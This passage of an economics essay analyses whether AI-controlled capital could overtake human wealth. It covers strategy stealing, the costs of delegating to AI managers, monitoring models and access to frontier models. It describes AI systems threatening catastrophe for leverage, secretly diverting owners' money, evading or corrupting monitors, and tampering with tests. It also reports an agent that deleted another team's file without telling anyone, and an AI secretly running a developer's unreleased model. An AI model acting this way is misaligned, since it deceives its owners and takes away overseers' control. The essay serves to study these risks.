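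Davidson thinks AI systems could still end up controlling capital even if AI-owned capital doesn't earn a higher return. The law might let them own property and keep what they earn, or AI managers that only partly share their owners' aims might make more and more decisions for them.

One commenter replied that people might receive the income in name only. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king now has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that British monarchs knew they were losing this power. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others.

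An investor who never checked on an AI manager might be easier to fool than a king, so Davidson's argument works only for owners whose AI is trustworthy. Owners who are less sure of theirs have to supervise it and bear the delegation costs.

### AI systems that people can't align

Christiano listed eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Several, such as changes in human values from one generation to the next, have little to do with growth. Others could give AI-controlled capital a lasting advantage or a one-time gain, or transfer wealth to it.

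Christiano considers AI alignment the most important reason people might be unable to copy an AI's strategy. People can copy the strategy "build a very capable AI and let it invest" only if they can build a capable AI that pursues their goals. Suppose the AI systems that people can trust earn 10% a year, while more capable systems that nobody can control earn 20%. If people stay with the trustworthy systems, their wealth grows 10 percentage points a year more slowly, and AI-controlled capital goes from 1% of all wealth to half in 46 years. If they give their money to the more capable systems, they see the higher return on their statements, but they lose control of the money, so the wealth passes to the AI systems immediately.

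The gap would close once researchers learned how to align the more capable systems. If that took ten years, the AI share would rise to about 2.7% and then stop. Davidson thinks partial misalignment might not last long, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on the problem, each thinking over 100 times faster than a person. This would help only if those systems did the research honestly. A commenter on Davidson's post expects safe systems to perform so much worse than unsafe ones that competitors won't use the safe ones even when they can.

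Some people might also hand their resources to an unaligned AI when they could have used an aligned one. Christiano worried, in a comment on his own post, that they would do this because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### Protection, recklessness and threats

Human owners need to stay alive, and most AI systems that serve them would spend money on keeping them alive. An AI that cared only about its own goal could threaten to release an engineered disease or ruin ecosystems that people depend on. Christiano notes that machines are vulnerable too, because they rely on complex infrastructure. In the most extreme case, he thinks people could be put into storage and revived when it was safe, though he expects most people would hate the idea.

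The cost of protecting people doesn't necessarily create a lasting gap in growth rates. Suppose people have to spend an extra $5 trillion a year, about 1% of the world's wealth, on defences that AI owners don't need. All capital earns 5%, and everyone reinvests the rest. If the number of people to protect stays the same, the cost stays at $5 trillion a year, but it falls from 1% of human wealth to about 0.1% after 50 years. The AI share of wealth rises from 1% and levels off at about 1.25%. The gap in growth rates would last only if the cost kept growing along with wealth, as it might in an arms race.

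Recklessness could do more damage, because some risks fall on everybody. An owner who takes foolish risks with only their own money gains nothing in the long run, since betting too much slows growth, as the Kelly rule implies. But suppose an AI owner has a strategy that earns an extra 5 percentage points a year and carries a 1% chance each year of destroying the world. Its capital would catch up with human-controlled capital after 92 years, and the world would have about a 40% chance of lasting that long.

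People could copy this strategy, but it would be unwise, because if 99 human groups each took the same independent risk, the chance of disaster would be about 63% in the first year. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Christiano's post, pointed out that small groups have less reason than large ones to pay for safety that benefits everyone. The AI owner can be reckless partly because it benefits from the human majority's caution. Christiano doubts that recklessness matters much, since he thinks the world is more likely to be destroyed deliberately than by accident.

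A threat to destroy the world can transfer wealth without any difference in growth rates. In Christiano's example, one side has 1% of the influence and threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The other side can't profitably make the same threat, because it would be risking its 99% to gain at most 1%. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that nobody can change the total. If people gave in, the AI share would immediately jump from 1% to 50%. Even a demand for 1% of human wealth a year would nearly double the AI's wealth in the first year. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this problem is, but could imagine it being a big one.

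### Coordination and scruples

AI systems might find it easier than people to work together. Two systems with simple, explicit goals could agree on a compromise and then run all their capital as one fund, while people might still disagree about what they want. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems with 1% of resources form one efficient coalition, and people can't organize the other 99% into 99 equally efficient coalitions.

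If merging saved the AI systems 2% of their wealth every year, for example by avoiding duplicated research, they would have a lasting advantage of 2 percentage points a year. A one-time saving would give them a single gain. The advantage can't be larger than what a big coalition saves, and people can get much of this saving too. Investors who disagree about almost everything already pool their money in funds, because they all want a return and can divide it afterwards. Christiano also suggests lotteries, in which a hundred groups with $10 billion each, for example, could pool their money and draw lots for control of the whole $1 trillion. Each group's expected share stays the same, and the winner has no partners to argue with. He thinks such arrangements would work reasonably well among people who trust one another.

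Scruples about how to make money are harder to get around. An AI owner willing to lie, bribe or pollute could use every method an honest owner has, and others too. Christiano accepts that strong scruples probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous. The dishonest owner has an advantage only while dishonest methods earn more than honest ones, and the most successful agent in the simulated vending business didn't need to lie.

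Wei Dai suggested in the comments on Christiano's post that an AI might choose a method, such as running programs that suffer, because people would find it too repugnant to copy. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible. An AI would gain from this only if the repugnant method worked nearly as well as the best alternative, since otherwise people could use the alternative and pull ahead.

### Strategies that people don't understand

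An AI might find a way to make money that no person could copy. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* distinguishes working out what a rival is doing from being able to do it. Hedge funds keep their methods secret, and a fund that learned a competitor was using machine learning might still have no engineers who could build the same system. More detailed knowledge makes up for a lack of skill, because a fund with the competitor's code and data could run the same system without having to build it. Skill can also make up for a lack of knowledge, because a sufficiently skilled fund could start with only the instruction to make as much money as possible.

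Dai suggested that an AI might follow a long-term plan that people and their own AI systems couldn't observe or understand. Christiano replied that they wouldn't need to observe it, because their AI would be skilled enough to look for a strategy using the same procedure the rival had used to find its own.

Dai doubted that an AI serving people could use that procedure. The rival plans directly for its long-term goal without having to consult anyone. Christiano wanted people to have "corrigible" AI systems, which let their users correct them and stay within what those users want. Dai argued that such an AI would have to go along with many of its users' mistakes. An owner might not see the value of a good reputation, or of a technology that takes ten years to develop, and might tell the AI not to invest in it. A rival with no such owner would make the investment and could take advantage of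 the mistake. Dai saw a basic conflict between deferring to people and competing successfully over the long run.

Christiano answered that the owner's instructions could be much broader than "start a car company". The owner would ask the AI to make money and keep the owner in control of the business and its profits. The AI would choose the methods, and it would know as much as any rival about which resources were worth having. Even if it understood nothing about the owner's final goals, it could gather resources useful for many goals. If the owner could see that rivals were gathering something more useful, the AI would do better by the owner's standards if it gathered the same thing.

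Dai replied with an example from chess. Someone playing against a superhuman program can see that it is getting better positions but not know how to respond. They can keep up only by letting their own program choose every move with the sole aim of winning. Christiano did not answer this point in that discussion.

An owner could let an AI make every decision about their money, as Davidson proposes and as Dai describes in chess. But a chess player can see who has won, while an owner who can see an account's balance may still not know whether the AI would hand over the money. Christiano himself wrote that a user may be unable to tell whether they are in control. Dai's objection therefore doesn't rule out equal growth rates, but owners who want their wealth to grow as fast as an AI's would have to trust their AI manager to hand it over, which they may be unable to check.

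### Stopping a strategy without copying it

Christiano notes that a large coalition of people can stop a minority instead of matching everything it does. For example, a majority could ban a reckless technology or refuse to pay anyone who made threats.

Taylor has a theorem about majorities that act together. In one game, every player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and only those who name the most popular number share the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number can expect at least 99.9% of the prize. The plan depends on secrecy, and Taylor thinks it is probably easier for a small coalition to spy on a large one than the reverse. An AI owner that learned of a planned crackdown could likewise move its money first.

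People would also have to agree to act. Davidson expects this to be fairly easy, because only a few governments and companies lead in AI, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. But he also describes how two countries could fail to agree. Each might want its own AI to inspect the code and training data of the other's AI, to check that it would keep a deal, but neither would let the other's AI in for fear that it would pass on secrets. A commenter added that even countries that want to cooperate have no obviously correct way to divide the gains.

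Once they had agreed, people would need to catch enough of the AI systems that broke the rules and punish them heavily enough. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a population in which aligned AI systems leave some of their resources to people and misaligned ones keep everything. Systems multiply in proportion to what they keep. Misaligned systems spread if

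q × σ < x

where q is the chance that monitors catch a misaligned system, σ is the share of its resources they then take away, and x is the share that aligned systems leave to people. If aligned systems leave people 20%, monitors that catch half of the misaligned ones have to take at least 40% of their resources.

The monitors might themselves be AI systems drawn from the same population. As misaligned systems spread, fewer of the monitors do their job, and q falls. Mohseni shows that this creates a tipping point, at which the misaligned share of the population is

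1 − x ÷ (q₀ × σ)

where q₀ is the chance of detection when every monitor is honest. Suppose x is 20% and monitors take 80% of what a misaligned system has. If honest monitors catch half of the misaligned systems, the tipping point is 50%. Below that the misaligned systems die out, and above it they take over. If they get better at hiding and honest monitors catch only 30%, the tipping point falls to about 17%. Mohseni recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch. The result depends on the assumption that systems that keep more also multiply faster, which would not hold if people decided which systems to copy and chose the aligned ones.

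People also need some power over AI systems for a sanction to work. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an AI so much stronger than people that it could take whatever they produce, but people can threaten to produce only enough to live on. This makes taking everything unprofitable, so the AI takes only part. The threat works as long as the AI wants what people make.

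Mohseni considers what happens when it no longer does. People can then stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AI cares about them or they can destroy enough of its output. The fraction they can destroy of what the AI could produce with all the world's resources has to exceed the share of resources that people need. Suppose people need 10% and could destroy $10 trillion of AI output a year. That would be enough if the AI could produce $50 trillion a year, because they could destroy 20% of it. If the AI could produce $200 trillion, they could destroy only 5%, which would be too little unless they found ways to do more damage as the AI economy grew.

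## What owners lose by delegating to AI

People can copy an AI's strategy by letting AI systems manage their money, but delegating costs them money in four ways. They pay to have the manager's work checked. They lose the return their money would have earned while a decision is pending. They lose money when the manager, or a person who overrules it, makes a mistake. The manager may also divert money or effort to ends other than the owner's.

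Suppose a family has a $10 million fund run by an AI manager. Each year the family pays $50,000 to have the manager's work checked, loses $20,000 of returns while approvals are pending, and loses $30,000 to mistakes. The manager also diverts $10,000. Delegation therefore costs the family $110,000 a year, or 1.1% of the fund, so a fund that would have grown by 5% grows by 3.9%. The family could save money by checking less, but would then probably lose more to mistakes and diversion.

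### Money used up and money kept

Where the lost money goes matters far more than how much is lost. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, everyone earns the same return, and supervision costs people 1% of their wealth a year. If that money is used up, AI-controlled capital grows 1 percentage point faster per year and takes about 460 years to reach half of all wealth.

Now suppose people pay for no supervision, and their AI managers divert 1% of human wealth a year, keep it and invest it. People's wealth again grows 1 point more slowly, but each diverted dollar also adds to the other side. The world's total wealth grows as before and only its division changes, so after T years

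human share = 99% × e^(−0.01 × T)

The human share of capital falls to half in about 68 years. In the first year, the diverted money alone roughly doubles what AI systems own, so the gap between the growth rates of AI-owned and human-owned capital starts near 100 percentage points a year. It shrinks to 2 points by the time the two sides own equal amounts. The AI systems' starting share hardly affects the timing, because if they began with nothing, they would reach half in 69 years.

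| Yearly loss, as a share of human wealth | Years to parity if the money is used up | Years to parity if AI systems keep and invest it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 683 |
| 0.5% | 920 | 137 |
| 1% | 460 | 68 |
| 2% | 230 | 34 |
| 5% | 92 | 14 |

Agents might waste much of what they divert. If they took 1% a year but kept and invested only a tenth of it, they would need 230 years to reach parity.

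While AI holds 1% of wealth, a dollar diverted to AI raises the ratio of AI to human wealth about 100 times as much as a dollar spent on supervision. An owner looking at one account has no reason to notice the difference, because the account loses a dollar either way. That owner wouldn't spend $2 on checks to prevent $1 of diversion, even though it would help people as a group keep their share.

### What human managers take

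Owners already accept costs of this size when they delegate to people. According to the Investment Company Institute, US stock index funds charged about 0.05% of assets in 2024, and actively managed stock funds about 0.64%. Hedge funds traditionally charge 2% of assets and 20% of profits. A 2020 study by Itzhak Ben-David, Justin Birru and Andrea Rossi found that, over 22 years, hedge fund investors received 36 cents of each dollar their money earned above the risk-free rate.

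Company executives are expensive too. Lucian Bebchuk and Yaniv Grinstein calculated that the pay of the five best-paid executives at each US public company added up to about 10% of the companies' combined earnings in 2001–2003. For a company that earns 5% of its market value a year, that is 0.5% of its market value. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate that corporate fraud destroys another 1.6% of the value of large US companies' shares each year, though much of this loss is damage to the companies' reputations, which managers don't profit from.

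An AI manager that cost 1% a year would look fairly ordinary. But when a human manager overcharges or steals, the money stays under human control. Suppose a family replaces a human manager who takes 1% a year with an AI system that secretly diverts 0.5%. The family's wealth now grows half a percentage point faster a year. If every owner made the same switch and the AI systems invested what they took, the AI systems would hold half of all wealth in about 137 years.

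### How markets restrain diversion, and how they can fail to

Diversion also depends on how much an agent gives up by neglecting its owner's work. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which firms own AI computing capacity but can't enforce how their agents use it. Each agent uses an amount a for the firm's work and diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing what the test was meant to measure. It chooses b to maximize

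m × profit + ψ × ln(1 + b ÷ b₀)

The second term is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. ψ (psi) is how much it cares about that score, and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion stops adding to it. The remaining quantity, m, is the fraction of profit that firms expect to keep, given the risk of a common loss, such as a failure that spreads through shared computer systems. If all agents together divert X, then

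chance of a common loss = 1 − e^(−ξ × X)

where ξ (xi) measures how dangerous diversion is. An agent stops diverting more when another unit of computing would be worth as much to it in useful work as in the unauthorised task:

m × γ × output ÷ a = ψ ÷ (b₀ + b)

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which output rises when useful computing rises by 1%.

The scarcity of useful computing limits diversion. When agents divert more, less computing is left for useful work and firms want fewer workers, so wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful computing then earns more, which gives agents a reason to return to useful work. But more diversion also raises the risk of a common loss, which lowers m without affecting the agent's score. This makes useful work less attractive, so agents divert even more.

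Pinter shows that the economy has only one equilibrium if the chance of a common loss is fixed, but can have several if it depends on diversion. In one example, a common loss destroys 99% of output and there are three:

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss (100 = no diversion) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99 |
| 35% | 83% | 92 |
| 87% | 99% | 66 |

The agents and firms are identical in all three rows, but agents divert more when they expect others to divert more. The middle outcome is unstable because a small change in expectations moves the agents away from it. If the agents cared slightly less about their score, they could all choose to divert nothing, so an agent with the wrong goals doesn't necessarily act on them. If they cared roughly 20% more about their score, only the outcome with very high diversion would remain.

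More supervision doesn't always help in this economy. When every firm checks its agents more, useful production and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and gives agents less reason to do it. Pinter finds that firms do better to move some spending from computing capacity to checking, because this can keep useful output about the same while agents divert less.

Pinter asked four leading language models for plausible values, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of computing capacity, with a yearly chance of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. These are guesses by AI systems about AI systems, and the low diversion figures come mostly from the guesses themselves. Diversion is also measured here as a share of computing, and the same loss would be a much smaller share of the owner's wealth. If computing made up a tenth of an owner's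 wealth and earned 20% a year, diverting 6.6% of it would cost the owner about 0.13% of wealth a year.

Agents in Pinter's model get a score from diversion and accumulate nothing, so their owners' losses belong in the slower column of the diversion table. A model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes is closer to the faster case. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarizes the model, in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant machines" make copies faster than the rest, and nobody can perfectly tell them apart from machines that work properly. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over, AI produces only more AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Each machine diverted to copying adds machines that can make further copies, much as stolen money earns interest for the thief.

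### Cheating rates and diversion rates

Several groups measure how often AI agents cheat, though nobody has measured what fraction of their owners' wealth the agents divert. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for the 20 models range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The uncertainty is large (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but far too small to explain the difference between the best and worst models.

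Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The other team lost a file, but the agent gained nothing it could invest. To turn a cheating rate into a diversion rate, an owner would need three more numbers:

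yearly diversion = tasks per year × cheating rate × wealth at stake per task × fraction taken

Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a year, each involving 0.1% of the owner's wealth, and cheats on 4.1% of them. If it takes a tenth of the money each time it cheats, it diverts 0.41% of the owner's wealth a year. If it only fakes test results, it diverts no money, though the owner may lose some through bad work. An agent that cheated only once could do far more harm by taking the whole fund.

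User complaints also suggest that most misbehaviour does little lasting harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 41% of the incidents as doing no real damage and 38% as causing recoverable losses. Another 17% were hard to put right, and 3.4% did irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and users may never notice a diversion that an agent hides well.

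Tests can also miss cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks the rules. It uses an AI monitor to review the agents' reasoning and actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. However, a test built around tempting shortcuts may produce more cheating than ordinary work would.

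### More work than people can check

Supervision gets harder as agents do more. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the limit on growth will be people's capacity to check what AI systems have done. In their model, firms give a task to AI when that costs less than a worker's wage. Whether anyone checks the result depends on a separate cost:

cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

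A person can check a short piece of writing in seconds, but may need years to find out whether an investment was good. When checking costs more than the firm is willing to pay, the firm uses the AI anyway. Some of this unchecked work looks fine and fails to do what people wanted, and Catalini and colleagues call the resources it consumes a leak:

leak = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × AI work

where s is the share of AI work that people can afford to check and τ (tau) is alignment, from 0 to 1. The leak then comes out of what the economy could have invested:

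change in capital = output − human consumption − leak − wear

Suppose capital is worth 400, output is 100, people consume 76 and wear costs 20. Without a leak, capital grows by 4, or 1% a year. Now suppose AI does work worth 40. If people check 80% of that work and alignment is 0.9, the leak is 0.8, or 0.2% of capital, and growth falls to 0.8% a year. If they check only half and alignment is 0.7, the leak is 6, and capital shrinks by 0.5% a year.

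Catalini and colleagues expect both s and τ to fall unless people work to keep them up. Experts learn by doing routine work, so when AI takes over that work, fewer juniors become experts and checking costs more. Alignment needs continual upkeep, settling at

τ = oversight ÷ (oversight + η × gap)

where oversight is the share of human time spent steering and checking AI, the gap is how far the share of tasks AI can do exceeds the share people can check, and η (eta) is how quickly unchecked systems drift. With η = 1 and a gap of 0.4, spending 10% of human time on oversight keeps alignment at 0.2, and spending 50% keeps it at 0.56. Firms would choose too little oversight, because each pays the full cost of its own checks while much of the benefit goes to others.

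These results depend heavily on the assumption that only people can check AI work reliably. AI checkers are much cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues assume that these checkers share the blind spots of the systems they check, and don't estimate how often this happens. Some work, such as a mathematical proof, is easy to check without understanding how the AI did it. Investment can only partly be checked this way, because a fund can report steady gains for years while taking a hidden risk that eventually ruins it.

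The capital equation subtracts the leak from human wealth without adding it to anyone else's, so a leak of 1% of human wealth would again mean 460 years to parity. For the human share to halve in 68 years, a second equation would have to add the leak to AI-controlled capital. Bad work that merely wastes electricity wouldn't increase that capital.

### When a human supervisor improves the result

A supervisor who overrules a better decision-maker adds errors on top of the cost of supervision. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do better where people had been ahead of the AI, and worse where the AI had been ahead. Two of the experiments illustrate the pattern:

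| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

A drop from 73% to 69% would cut growth per bet by a third for an investor who bets at even odds and follows the Kelly rule.

In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored around 90%. The doctors with GPT-4 often didn't use its answers when they were better than their own.

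Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and colleagues found in 2024 that an AI analyst beat most human analysts at forecasting share prices, but that combining its forecasts with theirs improved the results and removed many of the extreme errors. The human analysts helped most with companies whose value was hard to judge from public data, such as those in financial distress. A formula combined the forecasts, so no analyst could overrule the AI out of overconfidence.

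All these studies used AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026. If the pattern in the MIT review holds, human judgement will improve fewer decisions as AI gets better. Owners could still protect against diversion by having people check where the money went, which would cause fewer errors and less delay than letting them second-guess each investment.

### AI owners have managers too

An AI system with a large fortune would also have to delegate, to copies of itself or to other models. It avoids these costs only if its agents share its goals and carry them out well. Vaid's experiments on cheating suggest that copies can't be relied on to do this. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen a teammate do it. An AI owner that couldn't trust its copies would have to pay to check them. If that cost 0.6%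 of its wealth a year while people paid 1%, its wealth would grow only 0.4 percentage points faster than theirs, and it would take about 1,150 years to reach parity.

Hadfield and Koh point out that an AI agent's preferences could also shift over time, or that the agent might deliberately give its future self different ones to better serve its present aims. They also cite research questioning whether language models have stable preferences at all. An AI owner that kept its old model to avoid this risk would fall behind owners with newer ones. If it instead handed its wealth to a more capable successor, it would face the same problem as a person choosing an AI manager, and might be no better at telling whether the successor shared its goals.

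Diversion among AI systems affects the human and AI shares of capital differently than supervision does. If a copy or successor steals from the AI system that made it and invests the money, wealth moves from one AI owner to another and total AI-controlled capital doesn't fall. People would gain only if the copy or successor served human goals, because its wealth would then be human-controlled.

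## Unequal access to the best models and investments

An honest AI manager can still earn its owner a poor return if it runs on an outdated model, or if the owner isn't allowed to buy the best investments. Most people might then fall behind investors who have the newest models and shares in the fastest-growing companies. Nearly all of those investors are currently human too.

### How far ahead developers are

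Developers can use a new model before they sell it, and they don't sell every version to everyone. In spring 2026, Anthropic let only a handful of organizations use its first Mythos model because it considered existing safeguards inadequate. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version, Claude Fable 5, followed less than three months later. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for general sale, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2.

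Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ mainly in how strongly Anthropic restricts work on cybersecurity and biology. This difference hardly matters to someone picking shares or running a shop, but it could matter a lot to a drug company. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, Anthropic's scientists used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to speed up protein design about tenfold.

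People who can't or won't pay a developer can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can train their models for tests they have seen.

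Some users get a new model up to about three months before its public release, so a paying customer without early access can be that far behind them. Someone using only open-weight models is probably between six months and just over a year behind, including that delay. Both figures leave out any time that developers use a model before showing it to outsiders.

An AI that owns capital could easily be among the owners with the least capable models. Without a human backer, it might have to rely on open-weight models, because a developer can close a customer's account but can't take back a model that has been downloaded. To get ahead of people, it would need to control a developer's unreleased model, for example by secretly running that model on the developer's computers.

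### What a lead in time is worth

Four months of growth at 5% a year, compounded continuously, adds less than 2% to a fortune. At 60% a year it adds about 22%, so a four-month lead is worth much more in a fast-growing economy.

Imagine that better models gradually raise the return on capital from r₀ to r₁, and that one owner always earns what everyone else will earn L years later. If all owners reinvest everything, the leader's wealth relative to everyone else's is eventually multiplied by

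e^(L × (r₁ − r₀))

The leader's wealth grows faster only while returns are rising. Once they level off, everyone earns r₁ and the growth gap closes. A constant lead in time therefore produces a single gain, shown here for returns that start at 5%:

| Lead | Returns rise to 20% | To 60% | To 200% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.05 times | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 7 times |
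| 3 years | 1.6 times | 5.2 times | 347 times |

An AI owner that started with 1% of all wealth would end up with about 1.2% if it had a four-month lead and returns rose to 60%, or 78% if it had a three-year lead and returns of 200%. Current leads are far too short for the larger gain, but they could lengthen if a developer's best model sped up work on the next one, or if developers stopped selling access. A leader might also use a few months' head start to get something others couldn't get later, such as a patent or the best sites for power stations.

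### Companies that most people can't buy into

One commenter in the debate over gradual disempowerment complained that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Trammell and Patel see this as part of a longer trend. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Young companies often grow fastest while they are still private, so most of the gain goes to founders, early employees and large private investors.

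Trammell and Patel attribute the trend mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. Small investors can't afford to investigate it, so they offer less for a share than a large investor who can. Companies go public partly to reach a bigger pool of savings. If a few people owned almost everything, access to the public's savings would hardly be worth the cost of listing.

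Suppose private firms earned 15% a year and public ones 5%. With 19% of capital in private firms, corporate capital as a whole would earn 6.9% a year, and someone who could buy only public shares would earn 1.9 percentage points less than that. But the 19% figure covers all closely held companies, including slow-growing family businesses, and it isn't evidence that private firms earn more.

Ordinary investors can now buy shares in two of the three companies in the commenter's complaint. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the offering raised $81 billion and that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. OpenAI is still private and does not plan to list until next year, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion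 valuation* (Ortutay, 2026).

*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic allocated up to 20% of its offering to individual investors. That is at most $16 billion, or about 1% of the company, though anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares once trading began. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX had joined the S&P 500 by the day of Anthropic's debut, so funds that track the index did not yet hold their shares directly.

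Ordinary investors also missed the growth that came before the listing. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion when it filed to go public in early June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). Less than six months later, its offering price valued it at $1.5 trillion. Excluding the money raised in the offering, its value had grown by almost half. Missing one company's early growth is a one-time loss, but people who could buy each new generation of companies only after its fastest growth would have a lasting disadvantage.

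### Why richer investors earn more

Wealthy people also seem to earn higher returns on investments that anyone can buy. *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality* (Best and Dogra, 2023) cites a Norwegian study that found this even within the same type of asset. A Swedish study found a similar pattern but attributed most of it to rich people taking greater risks. Anyone who can afford the possible losses can earn a reward for taking risks, so the Norwegian result is better evidence that wealth itself brings an advantage.

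In Best and Dogra's model, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wealthier investors earn higher returns because they gain more from the effort of managing their wealth. If full-time research adds 5 percentage points to an investor's annual return, it brings in an extra $50 million a year on $1 billion, but only $500 on $10,000. The research is therefore worth a billionaire's time, while a small saver would earn more by working at a job.

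In the model, people differ only in their starting wealth, and each divides their time between a job and managing their capital. The return on capital is

p(e) × R

where R is what well-managed capital earns and e is the share of time spent managing it. p rises with e and reaches 1 for a full-time manager. Say that full-time managers earn 3%, other investors earn 2%, and everyone's impatience rate is 3%. The managers keep their wealth, while the others find saving unrewarding and gradually spend theirs. In the long run, a small minority holds all the capital and most people have none. This resembles Ramsey's conjecture, except that the people who lose their capital are just as patient as those who keep it.

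Best and Dogra find that narrowing the difference in returns between people who manage their capital full-time and those who don't can increase inequality in the long run, even though cheaper advice should help small savers. A person who could earn $50,000 at work needs $1 million to make full-time management worthwhile if it adds 5 percentage points to the return, but $10 million if it adds only half a point. When the gain is smaller, fewer people are rich enough to manage capital full-time, and each of them owns more.

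This result may not apply to an economy run by AI. It depends on people giving up wages to manage their wealth, and in a fully automated economy there might be few wages to give up. If AI managers earned the full return for everyone, p would be 1 at any level of effort, and there would be no reason for equally patient people to grow unequal in wealth. A small remaining difference in returns would also take a very long time to matter. The historical evidence is also mixed. Fees on US share funds fell from over 2% in 1980 to around 1% in 2007 while American wealth inequality rose, but other rich countries had the same innovations without the same rise in inequality.

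AI advice could still favour large fortunes if the best advice took a lot of computing. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). An analysis that produced 200 million tokens would cost $10,000. If it added one percentage point to the return, someone with $100,000 would be $9,000 worse off after paying for it, while someone with $1 billion would be almost $10 million better off. But ten thousand people with $100,000 each could pool their money in one fund and pay $1 each for the same analysis. Trammell and Patel suggest making pooling easier, for example by giving banks more freedom to invest their customers' deposits.

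### Rich people, poor people and AI systems

Most of this evidence concerns gaps between rich and poor people, which can become enormous without AI systems gaining much. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth, people with access to the best investments own 30%, and everyone else owns 69%. The first two groups' wealth grows at 10% a year and everyone else's at 5%. After 46 years, everyone else's share has fallen to 18%, but the AI share has risen to just 2.6%. It can never pass 3.2%, because the wealth of people with access to the best investments grows as fast as the AI systems' wealth.

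If AI systems earned only the ordinary return, their share would fall to about 0.3% over the same period. They could well be limited to that return, because rules that keep ordinary people out of private investments would probably keep most AI systems out too. The commenter who complained about those rules agreed, but thought a few AI systems might gain access by working inside a successful new company, then quickly copy themselves and expand. Another commenter replied that people with the same access and AI help could expand just as quickly.

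Unequal access could still make it harder to limit the share of capital that AIs control. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public shares held by US households, and the poorest half own 1%. If a few thousand people owned nearly all human wealth, whether humans kept their share of capital would depend on how those few spent and invested it.

### The aristocrats who lost their position

Beren Millidge argues that people could own all the capital when advanced AI arrives and still lose control of the economy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics. Factories, canals and railways needed huge investments, which the aristocrats seemed well placed to make. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, and in many countries this happened without violence.

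Land had stopped being the most valuable kind of capital. Industrialists could earn higher returns and expand much further than farmers could. Landowners might have kept up by buying a share of every new business, but founders had little need to sell shares, because they often started with a small loan, bought one factory and expanded out of its profits. Landowners also knew too little about manufacturing to judge what a factory would earn on their land, so they couldn't charge enough rent to capture its profits.

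An investor who holds the whole market keeps a constant share even against traders who know more, but only if the market includes the new companies. Many people today are much less diversified. Trammell and Patel note that about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, usually their homes. An ordinary house contributes nothing to making computers or robots, so its owner would be in a similar position to the aristocrats.

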